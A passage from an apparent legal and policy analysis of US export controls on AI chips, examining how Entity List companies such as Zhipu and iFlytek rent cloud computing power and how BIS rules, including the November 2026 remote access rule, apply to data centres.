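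The remote access rule goes further than section 744.11 for Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from Country Group D:5. A French developer that rented enough Malaysian servers to train a model for Zhipu could therefore bring the data centre under the rule, even though Zhipu would have no role in the transaction under section 744.11.

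**A listed provider.** If BIS lists the cloud provider itself, suppliers need a licence to sell it any new hardware its entry covers, whoever its customers are, because the provider is the purchaser and recipient of every server it buys. BIS has said it will consider Entity List designations for foreign persons involved in evading the remote access rule. It cannot use section 744.11 to list a US person, so American cloud companies do not face this threat.

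Listing a provider would also take time to have much effect on its existing customers, because the provider could keep renting out the servers it had already bought, including to Zhipu, until they broke down or became obsolete.

When the provider is listed and the customer is not, the customer may become the exporter, because uploading proprietary American software to the provider's servers could count as sending an item to a listed party. The EAR exclude some encrypted transfers, but Friling Law stresses that the sender must meet every condition and that the exclusion does not authorise access to unencrypted material. A server ordinarily has to decrypt a program before running it, so the exclusion suits storage better than computing.

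### Servers with an unlawful history

The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The Entity List works mainly through the fifth, which BIS summarises as "Export or reexport to prohibited end uses or end users". General Prohibition Ten covers much more than exports. It forbids people to sell, store, use, lend, service or otherwise deal in an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur.

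This can make it unlawful for a cloud provider to run a server. Suppose a Malaysian company bought servers as Zhipu's agent, told the exporter they were for its own use and put them in another firm's data centre. That firm exported nothing, but once its managers know how the company obtained the servers, they need BIS's permission to keep storing and servicing them. They would need it even if the servers were rented to a local university, because the violation concerns the servers and not their current user.

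BIS has applied General Prohibition Ten to Chinese chips as well as American ones. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reports that BIS warned companies in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910 series was presumptively subject to the prohibition. A provider therefore cannot assume that using Huawei's chips in its data centre avoids the EAR.

However, General Prohibition Ten depends on another violation. A provider that lawfully bought its servers does not break it by renting them to Zhipu, unless the rental or something connected with it breaks another part of the EAR. If renting is outside the EAR, knowing who Zhipu is does not by itself put the provider in violation.

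BIS's claim about its 2023 chip rule could change that for some providers. If BIS is right, some data centres may be full of unlawfully exported servers. A provider that knew all the facts but thought the shipments were legal could argue that it did not know of a violation. That argument is harder to make about anything the provider does with the servers after BIS published its view. WilmerHale notes that BIS has also said companies that violated the older requirement should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

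### Subsidiaries, resellers and the Affiliates Rule

Zhipu could use a subsidiary, a joint venture or an independent reseller instead of signing a cloud contract in its own name. Section 744.11 treats these intermediaries differently.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains why the agency no longer thought restricting only the listed company was enough. Listed companies could set up new foreign companies to get around their restrictions, and BIS then had to publish further rules to list the new ones. The Affiliates Rule's 50 percent test would automatically cover such companies, whether they are owned directly or indirectly.

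National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30 and 20 percent together meet the 50 percent threshold. If the owners' entries differ, BIS applies the most restrictive requirements to the company they own. The rule depends on ownership, not control, so Zhipu could hold 49 percent of a joint venture and appoint most of its board without bringing it under the rule. BIS called such ties a red flag requiring more investigation, and asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. The rule also excludes US companies, even if a listed party owns them outright.

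The rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers. BIS said it could hold exporters strictly liable for unauthorised shipments. It also said that an exporter unable to determine a listed party's share in a customer must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. The government's screening list would no longer be complete, because it includes listed parties but not all the companies they own.

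The rule was in force for about six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, before BIS suspended it. According to Crowell & Moring, Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in exchange. The latest extension of the rule's suspension runs through 10 January 2027, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the requirements will then return unless BIS acts again.

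Crowell & Moring also advises that the duty to resolve doubts about ownership still applies during the suspension. That advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which suspended the rule's amendments to part 732, including the new red flag. But the older warnings about fronts and diversion still apply, so an exporter cannot ignore a customer's obvious connection to Zhipu.

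The Affiliates Rule makes almost no difference to an ordinary rental. Suppose a wholly owned Singapore subsidiary of Zhipu rents processors from the Malaysian provider. While the rule is suspended, the subsidiary does not count as listed. If the rule returns in January, the subsidiary will face the same restrictions as Zhipu, but those restrictions apply to items. If Zhipu can rent processors because the provider sends it no item, so can its subsidiary.

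Ownership would matter a great deal if section 744.11 covered renting, either because BIS adopted the control reading or because it gained and used a power to license services. Zhipu's provider would then need a licence, but without the Affiliates Rule, Zhipu could have its subsidiary sign the contract instead. BIS would have to prove that the subsidiary was a front or add it to the list, and Zhipu could set up another. A ban on renting to listed companies by name would therefore be very easy to avoid.

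The Affiliates Rule would make this harder but would not cover independent resellers. A Singapore company with no listed owners could rent the servers and sublet them to Zhipu. The reseller would not be an intermediate consignee, because it would never take possession of the servers. On the control reading, Zhipu would still be the end user, because section 748.5 excludes intermediaries from its definition of an end user. But the Malaysian provider might not know that Zhipu was involved.

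The remote access rule addresses both problems for large rentals to Chinese companies. Its headquarters test already covers their subsidiaries, and the rule counts Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through an intermediary, and that BIS expects data centres to check both who owns and who controls their customers.

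The suspension of the Affiliates Rule therefore matters more for listed companies outside Country Group D:5. For example, an unlisted Indian subsidiary of a listed Indian company does not need to rent controlled servers if it is not acting as a front, because neither the headquarters test nor its parent's listing currently stops it from buying them for its own use.

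## What is known about listed organisations renting computing power

Companies rarely publish their cloud contracts, but Chinese universities and state-linked laboratories post many of their planned purchases as public tenders. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reviewed more than 50 tenders for the Reuters article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, all posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. They found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 asked for Amazon Web Services (AWS) by name and went through Chinese intermediaries.

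The Reuters article names these buyers, all from the first half of 2024:

| Buyer | What it sought | Supplier | Outcome | On the Entity List at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 cloud servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Hefei company fulfilled the tender | No, but BIS listed the university in May |
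| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers, for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | Yunda Technology | Supplied | Not reported |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing, for 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) | Not reported | The lab says it did not go ahead | Not reported |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Supplied | Not reported |

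Reuters gave the Entity List status of only one of the 11 organisations, USTC, so its review doesn't show how many of them were listed. The review also can't be used to estimate the total, because a private company such as Zhipu can rent servers without publishing a tender.

A tender shows that an organisation wanted a service, but the organisation may never have received it. Zhejiang Lab wrote that Alibaba could not supply enough computing power for the lab's language model, GeoGPT, but a spokesperson later said that the lab had not bought the AWS services. Reuters could not establish whether it had. Sichuan University bought tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge for using an AI model. It was therefore not renting chips but paying for answers from a model that somebody else was running.

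### USTC's order for 500 servers

USTC's order was much larger than the others, at 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the Financial Times, reported that renting one such server cost about $6 an hour in Chinese data centres and $10 in the United States. At the Chinese price, running USTC's 500 servers continuously for a year would cost about $26 million. At the American price, Shenzhen University's $28,000 would pay for one server for less than four months, which is enough for experiments but not for training a large model.

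The Suzhou institute published its tender in March 2024, and a procurement document in April showed that the Hefei company had fulfilled it. BIS added USTC to the Entity List in May, for acquiring American technology for quantum computing that could help China's military and for involvement in China's nuclear programme. The tender therefore shows that an organisation could arrange a large rental shortly before BIS listed it, but not that any organisation did so while listed.

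Reuters did not report whether the rental continued after May. If computing power is a service, as BIS holds, the listing alone would not have ended the rental. The listing might not even have covered the institute if it is separately incorporated.

It is also unknown where the servers were. Reuters could not identify the underlying cloud provider, and neither USTC nor the Hefei company responded to its questions. If the servers were in China, someone probably imported the A100s before the October 2022 controls or evaded those controls later. If they were abroad, the Hefei company was reselling access to another provider's machines.

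### American providers and Chinese intermediaries

Intermediaries make it harder for a cloud company to know whether it is serving a listed party. Shenzhen University, for example, bought access to Amazon's servers through Yunda Technology. If Yunda held the account, Amazon could not have learned who was using the servers by checking the account holder's name against the Entity List.

Amazon openly sought Chinese customers. Two former executives told Reuters that the company had dedicated sales teams for them in China and overseas. After Reuters asked about this business, Amazon removed several promotional posts and added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China cloud regions. A spokesperson said that AWS complied with all applicable US trade laws, which is plausible given BIS's view of rented computing.

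heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* described a report that Google and Microsoft, like Amazon, were willing to rent to Chinese customers. This is evidence of what Chinese companies in general could rent, but it gives little indication of whether any of the customers were on the Entity List.

### iFlytek's rented A100s

The clearest reported case of a listed party renting chips is that of iFlytek, which predates the Reuters review. BIS listed the company in 2019, and in March 2023 the Financial Times reported that it was renting A100s. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* reproduces part of the report, which relied on two staff members with direct knowledge of the matter.

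According to ForkLog's *Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*, the employees said iFlytek's inability to buy chips was not a problem because it could train its systems on other companies' computer clusters. They considered renting expensive but workable, and long-term use effectively the same as ownership.

iFlytek was under unusually heavy restrictions at the time. CSIS notes that in October 2022 BIS had extended further licence requirements, connected with supercomputers and chipmaking, to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and iFlytek was one of them. If the employees were right, even these additional requirements did not stop it from using the chips.

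The iFlytek case still depends on two anonymous sources. ForkLog, CSIS and Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services* all took the story from the Financial Times, so they don't corroborate it. But iFlytek's staff had no obvious reason to invent the story, and the chips they described were available to rent. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* gives the example of AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company that had bought chips before the ban and charged $10 an hour for access to eight A100s.

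AI-Galaxy's business also shows that a listed company did not necessarily have to rent computing power abroad. The "other companies' clusters" that iFlytek used could as easily have been in Shanghai as in Malaysia. A provider that had lawfully imported A100s before October 2022 could have rented them to iFlytek without sending anything across a border.

Accounts of the same report often mention SenseTime, a facial recognition company that BIS listed at the same time as iFlytek. SenseTime reportedly used intermediaries and unlisted subsidiaries to buy restricted equipment, which is evidence about how companies evade limits on purchases rather than about renting.

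### What Zhipu told investors

Zhipu, which sold shares in Hong Kong under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology, described its computing supply in a prospectus issued on 30 December 2025. This account is more recent than the iFlytek report and is stronger evidence, because a company can face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus.

When Zhipu played down its listing that January, it said it had all the core technology it needed to develop AI models, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. In its prospectus, Zhipu acknowledged that it could no longer buy AI chips subject to the EAR, and said it had bought no AI chips of any kind since the listing. It told investors this had not hurt its business because it didn't plan to build its own AI data centre and instead bought computing resources from cloud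 companies in China. It said those companies' services were not subject to the EAR.

A listed company has told investors in a formal document that it rents its computing power and that the Entity List does not prevent this.

According to Zhipu's prospectus, the company's sanctions lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons advised that suppliers could still provide listed companies with anything not subject to the EAR. Suppliers could also provide Zhipu's unlisted affiliates with items that were subject to the EAR, as long as the affiliates were not acting as fronts and did not pass the items on. (The chip rules would still apply to those affiliates.) The lawyers concluded that the listing would not have a material adverse effect on Zhipu's business.

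The prospectus also gives figures for Zhipu's five largest suppliers in each period. Adding them up by what each supplier sold shows how far the company has moved from buying hardware to renting it:

| Period | Computing services (million yuan) | Computing hardware (million yuan) | Supplier of both (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| 2023 | 159 | 237 | 124 |
| 2024 | 1,007 | 191 | 0 |
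| First half of 2025 | 780 | 0 | 0 |

Zhipu paid these suppliers 780 million yuan (about $108 million) in the first half of 2025, four times its revenue for the same period. They accounted for only about half of its purchases, so its total spending on computing may have been considerably higher. Its agreements with cloud providers generally ran for one to four years.

Zhipu made most of its move to renting before BIS listed it. The company said it had bought nothing subject to the EAR since August 2023, and computing services already made up most of its spending with its largest suppliers in 2024. The listing therefore cannot explain the move, and it seems to have closed off a source of supply that Zhipu had largely stopped using. The chip rules of October 2022 and 2023 are a more likely cause, although a fast-growing company might also have preferred to rent for ordinary commercial reasons.

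It is less clear how much Zhipu depended on American chips. The company told investors that it had not relied on any specific items subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025, although it had bought hardware containing American AI chips during that period. It may also have used such chips through its cloud providers. The five largest suppliers in the first half of 2025 were all based in Beijing or the eastern city of Jiaxing, but the supplier table does not list their chips or server locations. Zhipu's models can run on more than 40 kinds of chip, so some of the rented machines may have contained Chinese processors.

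Zhipu may have come to depend on computing abroad by late 2026, though this is only an inference from one anonymous source. The source told Reuters in November 2026 that the new restrictions, which apply to data centres outside China, could delay Zhipu's next flagship model. They should have made little difference if all of Zhipu's rented servers had been inside China. Its Chinese suppliers may have been renting out machines in other countries, or Zhipu may have found foreign suppliers after publishing the prospectus.

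Zhipu's prospectus warned investors that Congress or BIS might restrict cloud services for training AI in China, and cited American calls for tighter control of cloud leases. Its directors expected no material harm from being on the Entity List, provided the US did not widen its restrictions. BIS restricted these cloud services less than eleven months later.

### How much computing listed organisations rent

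These cases are not enough to work out how much computing power listed organisations rent in total. The Institute for Progress's estimate of Chinese rentals abroad, 24 percent, covers China's AI computing as a whole and does not separate listed organisations from other customers, so applying it to Zhipu or iFlytek would be a guess. The INF Tech and Tencent deals are also evidence only of Chinese demand in general.

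The estimate also leaves out rentals inside China, which may matter more to some listed companies. Zhipu named only Chinese suppliers of computing power, and the price of $6 an hour suggests that A100s were not especially scarce in Chinese data centres. But the A100 dates from 2020, and a company that needs thousands of newer chips may find them much harder to rent there.

Zhipu's spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power one listed company can afford. At $6 an hour per server, $108 million would rent about 4,100 servers, containing 33,000 A100s, day and night for six months. That is more than eight times the number of chips in USTC's tender. Zhipu may have rented different chips at very different prices, so the figure indicates only the rough scale.

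Cloud providers' billing records would be much better evidence than tenders or prospectuses, but they would still be incomplete. When a customer buys through a local reseller, as Shenzhen University did, the provider's records may show only the reseller's name.

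## Rules that reach remote users through conditions on the hardware

BIS can restrict who rents computing power by making its permission to ship chips to a data centre depend on who will use them remotely. The rental remains a service, not an item, and is outside the EAR. But a provider that rents to a prohibited customer may break a condition on its own hardware, and the company that supplied the hardware may have needed a licence to ship it.

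BIS was already using this method when it wrote its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which dealt with one such condition.

### A ban on "computational" access

A licence exception lets an exporter export goods without applying for a licence if it meets the exception's terms. License Exception APP covers computers and is named after adjusted peak performance, a measure of their speed. In 2009 its terms prohibited nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing computers or software exported under it, physically or "computationally". If a French university had imported a computer under APP, an Iranian researcher would not have been allowed to log in to it from home, even if the university sent her no software or technology.

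The applicant for the 2009 opinion argued that this restriction could not apply to APP machines in a cloud provider's shared pool, because nobody could tell whether a particular user was using one.

BIS accepted this argument for pools, but not for cloud computing in general. It said the restriction still applied to a computer whose owner used it to provide a service not subject to the EAR, as did similar conditions in individual licences. But BIS had intended the restriction for individual systems whose users could be identified, and enforcing it in a pool could also affect machines that had not been exported under APP. BIS therefore concluded that the restriction did not apply where a customer might be using several systems and nobody could distinguish access to one from access to another.

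That exemption would be of little use to most providers of AI chips today. Large customers often reserve particular machines, and even small customers may order a particular chip, as Shenzhen University did when it asked for A100 and H100 servers. A provider that sells access to H100s should be able to tell which customers are using them.

BIS has advised that a cloud provider need not ask about its customers' nationality. That advice would not have helped a provider with identifiable APP machines, because it had to keep Iranian nationals off those machines and could not have done so without asking. A provider may therefore need to check its customers because of the terms on which it got its hardware, even if the EAR do not cover its service.

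BIS has put similar terms in individual licences for AI chips. According to Mondaq, licences for shipments to the Middle East and elsewhere usually prohibit physical or virtual access by companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre in Riyadh that received chips under such a licence could not rent them to Zhipu. But BIS can attach conditions only where it requires a licence, and until November 2026 it did not in practice require one for ordinary shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. All four became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there rented computing power to China (National Law Review, 2026).

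### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

One BIS control did apply in those countries. Since 17 November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to send controlled chips and servers abroad "for an entity" that is a covered company. Unlike License Exception APP, the section does not mention computational access.

When BIS published the rule, lawyers described it as a control on deliveries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) summarised a related provision on foreign-made chips as covering items "to or for" such companies. It said the provision was meant to stop companies from countries of concern getting controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

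BIS explained in May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement from section 744.23 to section 742.6 for the more powerful chips and servers, those in the ".a" paragraphs. Exporters asked whether this older requirement was still in force because BIS had decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new ones. Both sections use the word "for", so its meaning matters under either.

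### The warning of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS published a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq describes three situations in which the EAR might require a licence:

- A supplier exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to someone, such as a cloud provider, knowing that they will be used to train a model for such a company.
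- A cloud provider that already has the chips transfers them with the same knowledge.
- A US person provides support, knowing that it may assist such training.

All three cases also require knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by or for military intelligence. These are the existing "catch-all" controls, which depend more on how an item is used than on what it is. A Malaysian provider that trained an ordinary commercial chatbot for Zhipu would not have violated them.

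Mondaq says that training a model for a Chinese company was not in itself a violation, but considers it a red flag. An exporter that sees a red flag must enquire further about the end use. In guidance from the same month, BIS also drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A supplier would have found it especially hard to rule out a military use for Zhipu's models, because BIS had listed the company four months earlier for advancing China's military modernisation.

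BIS also warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List if the models they trained for Chinese companies "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. This warning went further than the licence requirement, because a model could support such a use without the provider knowing of any plan for that use. BIS does not need to find a violation before listing a company, so a provider could follow the rules and still lose its supply of new chips.

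The statement may have made some providers more careful, but it did not prohibit ordinary commercial rentals. Tan was still calling them legal a year later.

### Lists of remote users for the H200

BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is the only one of these measures that uses the Entity List to decide who may rent. It allows case-by-case review of licence applications for chips below two limits, which Baker McKenzie gives as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, but its newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

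Applicants must certify that listed companies and other parties prohibited under part 744 will not get the chips or remote access to them, even after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). They must also give BIS a list of remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

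If the buyer is a cloud provider, the conditions also cover what its customers produce. Nobody may transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence without BIS authorisation. Prohibited parties may not have direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. An unlisted company therefore could not train a model on licensed H200s and then let Zhipu use it over the internet, even if Zhipu never used the chips itself.

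These conditions could greatly affect Zhipu, which told investors that it rented its computing power from cloud companies in China. If one of those companies gets H200s under a licence, it may rent them to an unlisted Shanghai start-up but not to Zhipu. It could still rent Chinese processors to Zhipu, or A100s it lawfully imported before the October 2022 controls.

While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, Zhipu's listing does not cover its unlisted subsidiaries. But if an exporter knows that one of them will be a remote user, it must include that subsidiary in the list of remote users in its licence application, and BIS can consider that when deciding whether to grant the licence. The list of remote users is less useful against customers who sign up after the application. From then on, BIS depends largely on a Chinese cloud company to screen other Chinese companies, some of which may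 rent through resellers.

The rule does not extend to data centres in other countries. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and for H200s reexported to China from other countries. The remote-user conditions therefore do not apply to a Malaysian company's data centre, where section 744.23 became important.

### The 50 percent test

In November 2026, in the explanatory text for its remote access rule, BIS said that section 744.23(a)(3) had never been limited to shipments in which a covered company was the ultimate consignee or end user. According to Holland & Knight, BIS argued that "for an entity" also includes shipments on behalf of such a company, for example when the company buys the hardware directly or indirectly, or when it is the "exclusive or primary" remote end user, with more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing.

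This could affect Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. If Tencent uses more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS thinks whoever shipped the chips to Japan needed a licence. BIS's example does not apply if the data centre is much larger and Tencent uses only a third of its computing power.

The test measures a customer's share of a data centre, while the new section 744.24 limits the amount of computing provided to all covered companies together, so the two can produce different results. The table below assumes that each data centre contains only H100 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200, and uses the new section's threshold of 12 million.

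| Data centre | Chinese customers | Does one have more than 50 percent? | Is their combined use above the new threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chips | One company rents all 500 | Yes | No (7.9 million) |
| 10,000 chips | One company rents 2,000 | No | Yes (31.7 million) |
| 10,000 chips | Five unrelated companies rent 1,500 each | No | Yes (118.7 million) |
| 10,000 chips | One company rents 6,000 | Yes | Yes (95.0 million) |

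BIS's reading of the older section therefore still matters for small data centres. It also avoids the problem BIS had with License Exception APP in 2009, because one can measure a customer's share of the whole without knowing which machine the customer is using.

However, 50 percent is not a clear safe limit. BIS gave majority use as an example of when hardware is "for" a company, so hardware might also be "for" a customer using 45 percent of a data centre built to its specifications. BIS's example also refers to a single entity, so it is unclear whether the combined 75 percent used by the five companies in the table would make the shipment "for" covered companies.

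### Did the 2023 rule already cover remote users?

The best argument for BIS's reading is that "for" normally means something different from "to". If Tencent signs a contract for a data centre's entire capacity and the provider then orders the servers, it is natural to say that the provider bought them for Tencent. BIS could have limited the control to consignees and end users, as it has in other parts of the EAR, but it chose a broader phrase. The reading also fits the aim of the chip rules, since a Chinese developer can train a model just as well in a rented data centre as in its own.

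In a 2009 opinion, BIS said that a service could be outside the EAR while a restriction on remote use still applied to the hardware. It could take the same position on section 744.23, which requires a licence to ship chips but not to rent them out.

License Exception APP expressly prohibited computational access, but section 744.23 does not. When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it had known how to write a restriction on remote users for at least 14 years. It instead used an ambiguous phrase and asked the public whether it should regulate cloud providers. The phrase does not include the 50 percent figure, which comes from BIS's 2026 explanation of it.

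BIS's later statements are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Its May 2025 policy statement addressed shipments to cloud providers that trained models for Chinese companies, and the examples depended on a weapons or military-intelligence use. If BIS already thought that majority use by a Chinese company was enough to require a licence, it left out what many of those suppliers most needed to know.

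BIS had another opportunity to address remote users in May 2026, when it issued guidance to clarify the 2023 requirement. The guidance did not mention them and began by describing exports "to" companies headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* accordingly described the requirement in terms of "the entity receiving the items".

Critics can also cite how BIS described the November rule, though this is weaker evidence. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not go as far. In its press release, BIS (2026) also said it was aligning protections on remote access with existing controls on "physical shipment". BIS could reply that the new control extends the old one to customers with less than half of a data centre, and that both apply to physical shipments.

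Law firms disagree about how clear the earlier rules were. Legal 500 states that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving remote access to restricted countries, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that Chinese companies had been able to rent this capacity abroad. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" it, and WilmerHale calls the question "less settled". Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past data centres as "significant but contestable". These firms advise companies that would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules, but even the more cautious firms do not treat BIS's view as having been obvious.

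BIS's reading is plausible for a data centre built and equipped for one Chinese customer. It is much less convincing for one whose operator bought servers for the general market and later found that a Chinese company was using 55 percent of them. In either case, there is little sign that BIS told exporters about this reading before November 2026.

That is the basis of the complaint that BIS is acting retroactively. BIS says it is explaining what the 2023 rule always meant, so formally it has not backdated a new rule. But a supplier that shipped servers to Malaysia in 2024 cannot now apply for a licence for that shipment. If BIS brought a case, the supplier could argue that it had no fair notice of the requirement, and BIS's own guidance would be its best evidence. As of 16 November 2026, BIS's *News and Updates* page showed no penalty based on this reading.

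### What voluntary disclosure would mean

BIS wants companies in violation of the older requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure to its Office of Export Enforcement. For a minor or technical violation, the company can send a short account, and the office tries to resolve the matter within 60 days. Disclosing a significant violation requires an initial notification and then a full report.

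Shipping many advanced chips without a required licence would probably count as a significant violation. Mondaq's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process And Penalty Guidelines* indicates that the fuller disclosure process covers the previous five years, which would include every shipment since the licence requirement began in November 2023. According to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies Of Critical Importance*, the outcome can range from no action or a warning letter to a settlement, formal charges or a referral for criminal prosecution.

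A company that disagrees with BIS has a difficult choice about whether to disclose. Disclosure would give BIS the facts for a case that it might otherwise never have brought. But since September 2024, the EAR have provided that BIS may treat a deliberate decision not to disclose an apparent significant violation as an aggravating factor. The company could say that it saw no apparent violation, but that is harder to maintain now that BIS has published its view.

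Two settlements in 2026 indicate how large the penalties can be. The German company Bosch disclosed that it had sent about $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List, and BIS set a penalty of $36 million, half the value of the shipments. The American equipment maker Applied Materials shipped $126 million of chipmaking machines to a listed company through South Korea and paid $252 million, which was twice their value and the most the law allows. At those rates, the penalty for $100 million of servers would be $50 million or $200 million. But the cases differed in more than disclosure, and suppliers of rented chips have an argument about notice that neither company could make.

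Suppliers and data centres also have to consider that either might report the other. BIS treats a disclosure about someone else's conduct as exceptional cooperation if it leads to an enforcement remedy, so whichever company reports the other could improve its own position.

A data centre that exported nothing may still have a reason to go to BIS. If BIS is right that the data centre's servers arrived unlawfully, General Prohibition Ten bars it from knowingly using or servicing them. Anyone can notify BIS of a violation and then ask for permission to continue otherwise prohibited activities. BIS said in its May 2026 guidance that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using their chips "because of this guidance", but this probably does not protect them from a different interpretation published six months later.

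### Listed companies outside China

BIS's reading of "for an entity" applies only to covered companies, but the Entity List includes companies from many other countries. In December 2024, BIS added Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean companies, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. Suppose a listed South Korean company with no Chinese parent rents 80 percent of a data centre in Japan. Because the company is headquartered in South Korea, section 744.23(a)(3) does not apply, which leaves the question of whether section 744.11 does.

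If the Japanese provider buys the servers for its own business, the South Korean company could have only one of the four roles in section 744.11, that of end user. BIS's phrase "remote end user" seems to support that.

The rest of BIS's argument, however, suggests that a majority remote customer is not an end user in the ordinary sense. BIS said that "for an entity" covers more than shipments to ultimate consignees and end users, and gave the majority remote customer as an example of what else it covers. If such a customer were already an end user, BIS would not have needed the broader meaning of "for". Section 744.11 has no equivalent phrase, although it does cover the purchaser in BIS's other example.

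BIS has used more flexible wording for some listed parties. Mondaq's summary of the footnote 5 rule, which covers chipmaking equipment, gives the same four roles only as examples of how a company might be a party to a transaction. That leaves some room to argue that other roles count too, but the rule does not cover AI servers.

BIS's reading therefore probably does not apply here, so the South Korean company can probably rent its 80 percent without anyone needing a licence under section 744.11. BIS could change this for future shipments by amending the section to cover items sent "for" a listed party, as well as transactions in which that party has one of the four roles. BIS would then require a licence to deliver the servers to Japan, and would not have to decide that renting them out was an export.

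## The November 2026 rule on remote access and what it means for listed companies

In November 2026, BIS wrote a control specifically for remote users, which again covers companies based on where they are headquartered and does not use the Entity List. The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) controlled chips and servers if the person doing so has knowledge that the items are for a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

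The section applies to hardware, as section 744.23 does. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, and the law firm Wiley concludes that the section narrows BIS's 2009 and 2014 position on computing as a service without entirely overturning it.

### Which chips, and where

The section covers the chips in control number 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in 4A090, along with the related ".z" items and associated software and technology. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad for companies that rent computing abroad, warns that the section does not cover every AI chip. It names Nvidia models from the A100 to the B300, as well as AMD's MI300X and MI325X.

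A company that knows of the restricted use cannot avoid the rule by assembling servers with covered American chips outside the United States. Foreign goods with a small enough share of American content are often not subject to the EAR, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the company cannot rely on that allowance in this case.

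The rule applies to data centres in any country except the United States. National Law Review points out that nobody has exported the chips in an American data centre, so there is no export, reexport or transfer (in-country) to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by US-headquartered companies, so the owner's nationality makes no difference. For example, Amazon would have to count the chips that its Chinese customers use in Frankfurt, but not those they use in Virginia.

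### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step in AI arithmetic, counts as two operations because the chip multiplies two numbers and then adds the result to a running total. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

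Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. By that measure 757 H100s come to 11,984,824, and one more brings the total to 12,000,656, just over the threshold. National Law Review worked out the equivalent numbers for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
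| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

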